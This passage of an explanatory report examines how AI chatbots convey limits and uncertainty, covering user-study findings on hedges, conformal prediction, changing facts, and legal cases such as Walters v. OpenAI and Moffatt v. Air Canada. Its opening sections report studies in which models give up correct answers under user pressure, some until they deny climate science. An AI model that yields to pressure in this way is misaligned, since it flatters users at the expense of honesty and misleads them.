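A warning that reaches the carer can still be lost in the next exchange, for example when the chatbot gives the right rate and the carer replies that a neighbour gets 80 euros.

A UNESCO and University College London report presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026 tested this kind of pressure on 15 models. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged the models' correct answers, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. All 15 eventually gave way, and users could talk some of them into denying that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change.

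When models changed an answer, about 80% of the time they did so at the first objection, which had no evidence behind it. InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, so the first objection alone probably caused a still large drop of about 25 to 28 points.

The climate study shows how often models give way under pressure. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) examines what happens afterwards, mostly in small open models. The researchers chose questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings, then pressed it to accept a false answer in up to four rounds, ending with an appeal to authority. When the model accepted the false answer, they saved the conversation and continued it from that point in several ways.

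| Model | Accepted the false answer | Then right in the same conversation | Then right in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 300 of 313 (96%) | 8% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 62 of 67 (93%) | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 199 of 241 (83%) | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 159 of 287 (55%) | 90% | 95% |

The first two models abandoned correct answers about equally often, but one returned to the right answer as soon as the researchers asked again, while the other rarely did. Llama had not lost the fact, since it usually gave the right answer in a new conversation.

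The questions in the last two columns also differed in wording, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter comparison with the same final question. Llama was right in 16 of 46 cases when given the whole conversation, and in 42 of 46 when a neutral exchange replaced it. They found no reliable difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in that comparison.

The script used to pressure the models was also unusually effective. When the researchers tried twelve other scripts on three of the models, the average rate of giving way was 13 to 29 percentage points lower. A carer who politely disagrees once puts less pressure on a model than the harshest stage of either study.

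Both studies tracked right answers, not warnings. A warning is probably easier to abandon than a right answer, because the model can drop "this may exclude a Northern supplement" without contradicting anything it has said.

### Statistical guarantees

Some developers want more than a warning that may not reach the reader. Statistical methods can provide two kinds of guarantee, both of which depend on test questions with known answers.

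Selective answering uses the confidence threshold described earlier, which the developer tests on new questions. If the chatbot answers 400 of them and gets 20 wrong, its observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. To be 95% sure the true rate is below 5%, the developer needs a threshold at which at most 12 of 400 answers are wrong.

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of withholding one. The procedure has four steps.

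1. Take 99 test questions. For each, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer looked unlikely to the model.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For each new question, list every answer with a score of 0.8 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.2.
4. The list will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

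If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The method is attractive because this holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model produces longer lists.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to 84 euros, 0.35 to 80 euros and 0.05 to 94 euros. The system lists 84 and 80. The list contains the right answer for most carers, but not for the carer in the North. The guarantee covers the average over all questions, so if fewer than a tenth come from the North, the system could fail on every one and still meet the guarantee.

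### What happens when the facts change

Both guarantees assume that future questions resemble the test questions. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new questions together would not change their probabilities. A change in the facts breaks this condition, even if users keep asking in the same words.

Suppose a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and 5% of its answers are wrong. Months later, a tenth of the questions it answers concern facts that have changed, and it confidently gives the old answer to all of them. Out of 1,000 answers, the 900 about unchanged facts include 45 errors, and the other 100 are all wrong. That makes 145 errors, so the error rate has risen from 5% to 14.5%.

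In general, if s is the share of answered questions whose facts have changed, e the old error rate and w the error rate on changed facts,

new error rate = (1 − s) × e + s × w

Even if only 1% of the answered questions concern changed facts, the rate rises to almost 6%.

The model's stated confidence stays the same throughout because the model has not changed, so an operator who monitored average confidence would see no problem. Raising the threshold would not help much, since the model assigns the same confidence to the old facts as to the others. Conformal prediction has the same weakness. If the model gives 80 euros a probability of 0.97, the list of possible answers contains only 80 euros.

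A separate check for age does much better, but the error rate is still above the promised 5%. The auditor's chatbot flagged 75% of changed facts and 20% of unchanged ones. If the system withheld every flagged answer, it would still answer 25 questions about changed facts, all of them wrongly, and 720 about unchanged facts, about 36 of them wrongly. That is an error rate of 8.2%. The system would also withhold 180 answers about facts that had not changed.

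Some versions of conformal prediction adjust the threshold as errors come in. Someone has to keep supplying them with the current right answers, which the original guarantee seemed to make unnecessary.

### Passing limits on as separate fields

The most direct fix is to replace sentences with a short record that the search agent fills in. The record could list the amount, the area it covers, the date it took effect, the date of the search, and anything the agent looked for but did not find. The source records described earlier supply most of these fields, but the last one, "no page found for the North", has to come from the agent.

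There is reasonable evidence that models use information in this form. Ahmed and colleagues found that large models used a rule's end date when a small table gave it. Dutta and colleagues tested something similar for claims made in conversation. When the stored history contained assertive false claims and the model's own false answer, models repeated the falsehood in 70 of 167 cases. When the history presented the claim as an unverified quotation, they repeated it in 13. The two histories differed in more than the label, so the label may account for only part of the drop.

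Shi and colleagues would go further and pass on part of the first model's internal activity, which holds more detail about its uncertainty than a score or a sentence. They accept that this makes the system harder to interpret. That seems unsuitable for the carer's chatbot, because an auditor couldn't read a list of internal numbers as easily as "no page found for the North", and agents from different companies may have no way to exchange them.

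Ordinary software can also display fields. If the screen always prints the area and date beside the amount, readers see them whatever the writing agent's style. *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) similarly proposes that tools summarising scientific literature should report how much they left out and how easily the reader can recover it. A benefits app could do this with a line such as "one condition not shown", linked to the condition.

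### Checking the final answer

An operator can also have software compare the finished answer with the record. If the record contains a failed search for the North and the answer never mentions regions, the software sends the answer back. It doesn't have to judge whether 84 is right. The check has to come after any shortening or conversion to speech, because those steps can remove the warning.

Checking whether a rewrite changes the certainty of its source requires a model as judge, and the one Belem and colleagues used was about good enough. They suggest rejecting rewrites that change the certainty, but did not test this. They did test instructing models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty, which cut the share of news-style sentences with altered certainty from 64% to 42%. The instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally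 common, which removes the overall bias but does not help the reader of an altered sentence. Because around 40% of sentences were still altered, instructions can reduce the number of answers a check rejects but cannot replace the check.

A badly designed check can remove good information. Dutta and colleagues tried one that made a model answer again in two new conversations if it had reversed its answer, and abstain unless the two agreed. This reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of 200 questions where the user's correction was right, right answers fell from 163 to 0, because the new conversations left out the user's evidence as well as the user's pressure. If a carer had pasted in the ministry's new rate, the check would have ignored it. Checking an answer against the documents and the user's evidence avoids this, as long as the system keeps both.

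### Testing again on a schedule

Regular tests against current answers can reveal errors that fields and checks will miss, such as when the ministry changed a rate last week but the search never found the page. Suppose the agency marks 200 answered questions each month and investigates if 17 or more are wrong. With a true error rate of 5%, it would have a false alarm about once every 40 months. If the error rate rose to 14.5%, the agency would almost certainly detect it in the first month.

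That works only if recent changes come up as often in the test questions as in users' questions, and if someone updates the answer key. The agency should also test the finished product, not only the model behind it, given the dispute over whether Claude's election answers differed between the developer interface and the app.

When an agency changes models, the new one needs to be tested too, because an upgrade may not preserve more of the agency's warnings. Peters and Chin-Yee got stable results when they gave several models the same texts again, but most of the newer models in their study overgeneralised more than the older ones.

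Testers also need to record their technical settings. When Dutta and colleagues replayed the same 46 saved conversations with Llama, it gave 7 right answers in an early run and 16 in a later one with corrected settings, although repeated requests within the later run gave identical output. An agency that saw a similar jump between months might credit a new prompt or a more current index when only the test settings had changed.

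## Does a stated limit change what users do or who is liable?

In experiments, hedged answers have made people more careful, but the effect depends on the wording and on whether people can check other sources. Warnings have also affected who is liable for a wrong answer, although two early rulings on chatbots reached opposite conclusions.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of these answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). The fourth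 group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the web.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answer | Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not asked | Not asked |

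First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" raised participants' accuracy by 9 percentage points and lowered their agreement with the AI and their confidence in it. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" had smaller effects on all three, and those effects could be due to chance. In their comments, participants who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the system's own limits, while those who saw impersonal ones more often blamed the question or conflicting sources, which may explain the difference.

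The group without AI did best, but that is weak evidence against using a chatbot, because few people would choose one that is wrong half the time.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as any other. Even so, people in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedge and 73.6% of those without one, compared with 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges. The hedges therefore seem to have worked largely as a general reminder to check the answers.

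Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time when it opened with "I'm completely sure it's". The rate was 68% for both the neutral "I would answer it's" and "I'm fairly sure it's", so people seem to take an answer without a hedge as a fairly confident one.

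### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how confident GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o were in their answers with how confident 301 people were after reading them. The researchers measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities. Participants saw only the answer and an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

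On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In comparisons of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models' confidence was therefore a useful signal of reliability that their explanations did not convey to readers.

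In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in explanations of three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Readers were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. Across the models, longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at spotting errors. Surrounding a caveat with background may therefore make it less effective.

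Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In this simulation, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They usually chose the model's answer, and when they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

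This result probably differs from Kim and colleagues' because Steyvers's participants had to rely on their own knowledge and the model's explanation, while Kim's could search the web. An admission of doubt is much more useful to someone who has another source. Adding "which the ministry lists on its benefits page" to "I'm not sure of the rate" tells the carer where to find it.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and people have since had more experience of AI errors. The models' accuracy has changed most, while readers' reactions to "I'm not sure" may have changed less, but that needs retesting.

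### Uncertainty displays in 2026

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), a newer experiment, had less encouraging results. Its 192 participants received eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of three uncertainty displays: a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a figure for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on the most uncertain words.

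None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer instead of checking outside sources. The bar and the diagram also made people less confident in their own answers, although those answers were no worse.

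One explanation is that the model's uncertainty figures were poor, since the researchers deliberately kept cases where it was confidently wrong. Yet the hedges in Kim and colleagues' study helped even though they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. A plain sentence at the start of an answer may work better than a graphic because it prompts people to check the answer, while a detailed graphic can suggest that someone already has. The two experiments differed in too many ways to settle this.

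### Warnings about the age of a source

All of these warnings were about the model's confidence. A warning about age, such as "this page predates the April change", could be more effective because it gives the reader a more specific task, finding a newer page. These experiments did not test that.

Tests on models offer a partial guide to how users might respond. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered 40 questions using stored information. It got none right with only an outdated summary, 39 with the current source, and all 40 with the current source, the old summary and a warning. Nearly all of the gain came from the current source, and the one extra correct answer could easily be chance. Ahmed and colleagues had found that large models made little use of a document's date but good use of a stated end date. A similar experiment on people could show them the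 same old page with no date, with a publication date, or with the line "replaced on 6 April", then count how many looked for the new rate.

Users often can't see how old the information in an AI search answer is. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes tests of AI search services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which may reuse a saved copy of a page after the page has changed. Only Anthropic's replies included the time each page was fetched. For the other services, the researchers could not confidently tell an outdated answer from one that was wrong for another reason, so an ordinary user is unlikely to be able to.

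The test also exposed an awkward incentive, because Anthropic's service disclosed the most and also had the clearest evidence of outdated answers. The researchers counted pages where a control answer matched the current page and the service's answer did not, which suggests an old copy, and pages where the reverse happened, which indicates ordinary error. Anthropic had 20 of the first kind and 3 of the second. The counts were 12 and 4 for xAI, 17 and 13 for Google, and 10 and 9 for OpenAI, all close enough that chance could explain the differences. A fetch time is still worth showing, although a service can fetch last year's ministry page today.

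### The cost of too many warnings

A hedge can lead readers to reject a correct answer. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of hedging separately for the AI's correct and incorrect answers.

| Share of people who ended with the right answer | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
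| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

First-person hedges lost 3.0 points when the AI was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong. If w is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, the hedge changes readers' accuracy by

gain × w − loss × (1 − w)

which is above zero when w is greater than loss / (loss + gain). On these figures, a first-person hedge is worth adding if more than about 26% of the answers that carry it are wrong. For an impersonal one, the share is about 43%. The thresholds are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis of fairly small groups, but they show why a hedge on every answer from an accurate system could do harm.

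Yes-or-no tests overstate the harm of doubting a correct answer, because anyone who rejects it ends up with a wrong one. In ordinary life, a carer who doubts the correct rate of 84 euros can phone the benefits office and lose only ten minutes.

In ordinary use, the auditor's chatbot flagged 211 answers in 1,000, and only 15 of those flags concerned facts that had changed. If a check takes two minutes, someone who checks every flagged answer spends about 28 minutes for each changed fact they find. Someone who follows a standing notice has to check all 1,000 answers to find 20 changed facts, which takes 100 minutes per changed fact.

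After finding that 13 of 14 flagged answers were still current, most users would reasonably start to skip the flags, including the one on the outdated answer. Psychologists call this fading response to a repeated signal habituation. The experiments could not measure habituation well because each person took part in only one session, which lasted about 20 minutes in the studies by Kim and Villavicencio. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently with repeated use. The 9-point gain from first-person hedges may therefore shrink over months of use.

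Cutting false alarms does more to prevent this than rewording the flag. If the chatbot flagged 2% of unchanged facts instead of 20%, it would raise about 35 flags in 1,000 answers, and 15 of them would be right.

A standing notice also repeats what many people already know. Many of Villavicencio's participants who saw no uncertainty display still checked the answers because they knew that AI makes mistakes. But a general warning can sometimes help. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust, and the random hedges in Kim's experiment seem to have worked partly in the same way.

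Kim and colleagues advise regulators against blanket requirements to express uncertainty, at least until more research is done. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells the kind of product such a rule would cover, but their figures support the advice. A rule requiring a hedge in every answer would be easy to enforce but could make users of an accurate system worse off.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

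A warning that fails to change what most readers do may still help the company in court. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) described the case as apparently the first such suit over a chatbot's output. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia state judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

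Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains why the warnings mattered. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's output that way. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not access the internet and had a knowledge cutoff date. According to Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl knew that the cutoff predated the lawsuit.

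This specific warning gave Riehl a reason to distrust that particular answer, but the judge also relied on general warnings. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a standing notice alone would have been enough.

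Riehl was also an unusually well-informed reader. He knew that chatbots invent things, sat on the foundation's board and realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. A reader who knew nothing about the foundation and had not heard of knowledge cutoffs might reasonably have believed it. The decision comes from a state trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it.

ChatGPT also answered after saying it could not open the document. NIST's knowledge-limits principle is ambiguous about whether a system must only state its limits or also enforce them, and ChatGPT only stated its limit. Declining to answer would have protected Walters as well as OpenAI.

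### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal had reached a different result a year earlier, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the decision, the chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied within the 90 days, and received no refund.

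Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on the linked page. The tribunal said Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and awarded Moffatt 650.88 dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

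The two cases involved different legal claims. Walters had to show that a reader could have taken the statement about him as fact. Moffatt, who had paid for flights because of the chatbot's answer, had to show that relying on it was reasonable and led to a loss. The tribunal also did not mention any warning from the chatbot that its answer might be wrong.

*Moffatt* is therefore stronger evidence about how correct information elsewhere affects liability than about how warnings do. A company cannot count on an accurate page to excuse a wrong answer, even when the answer links to that page. The tribunal's reasoning about double-checking suggests that a warning such as "please verify important information" might not have protected Air Canada either, but the tribunal did not have to decide that. It was also a small-claims case with little evidence. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms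 without supplying a copy, so the tribunal never considered how they might have affected the outcome.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on compensation for harm from defective products. It covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which Product Law Perspective (2026) still gives. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless a later modification or update is substantial.

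The directive defines software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. The recitals, which explain the articles, in the September 2024 text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) confirm that AI systems count as software, including those that people use over the internet.

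The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. It excludes purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt and will not help a carer who budgets with the wrong rate. Someone whose kidneys fail after a chatbot wrongly approves a combination of drugs might have a claim. The next table shows how the main arguments about warnings and updates would fare in such a case.

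| Argument | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| The company warned that the chatbot makes mistakes | Courts consider how a company presents its product, but a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe |
| The terms of use exclude liability | A contract cannot limit or exclude liability to the injured person |
| The user ignored the warning | Courts consider foreseeable misuse, including from lack of concentration, but may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault |
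| The defect appeared after release | This is no defence if it comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, within the company's control |
| A newer version would have given the right answer | That alone does not make the older version defective |

The rule on updates could matter most when sources are out of date. Suppose a medical society withdraws a recommended dose and a chatbot keeps recommending it because nobody has refreshed its index. The company can update the chatbot at any time, so the product is still within its control. An injured patient could argue that refreshing the index was an update "necessary to maintain safety".

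The company could reply that the recital on missing updates is mainly about security weaknesses and states that the directive creates no general duty to provide updates. It could also cite another recital, which excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. The patient probably has a stronger argument if the software chose or calculated the dose than if it accurately repeated a published guideline. Courts will have to decide which of these cases an AI-generated answer is closer to.

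The directive may also give disclosure duties more force. If a product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred, a court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Once the AI Act's duty to describe a high-risk system's limitations applies, a patient could argue that it is such a requirement. Claimants with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include tests showing that the company knew the chatbot gave outdated doses.

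### What eight US states allege

Consumer protection law covers a company's claims about its product as well as its warnings. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults.

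According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while it does these things. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that it will add more safeguards.

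These are allegations, and they concern far more serious harm than an outdated benefit rate. But they test whether a company can promote a product as safe and then rely on a small notice that the product makes mistakes. If the states win on this point, a company's advertising could weaken the protection it gets from its warnings.

### Whom a warning protects

OpenAI's defence against Walters gives some support to the worry that notices mainly serve developers. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company used its disclaimers to argue that ChatGPT's outputs are not statements of fact, and cited terms of use that make users responsible for those outputs. Some people suspect this motive when a system hedges, including one of Kim's participants, who thought the system expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong".

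Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer a standing notice. In Kim's experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system. Moving the warning from the answer to a notice or the terms of use avoids much of that reluctance and may keep some of the legal benefit. This may be one reason medical disclaimers have become less common.

A specific warning can protect the customer from a loss and the company from a legal claim. Moffatt telephoned Air Canada on the day of the chatbot conversation to ask how large the discount would be. If the chatbot had answered "I can't confirm that you can claim after travelling, so ask before you book", Moffatt could have asked about that on the same call. A customer who saw that warning and booked without asking would have had a weaker claim to have reasonably relied on the chatbot.

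A specific warning can also count against the company that gives it. If the chatbot can tell the carer that its page predates the April change, a court might reasonably ask why it did not look for the new page or decline to give the old figure. A vague notice avoids that question, so companies have a reason to prefer one unless courts give vague notices little weight. *Moffatt* and the EU directive's recital on warnings both suggest that courts may do so. *Walters* partly supports the opposite view, because the judge counted OpenAI's general disclaimers in its favour, along with the cutoff date.
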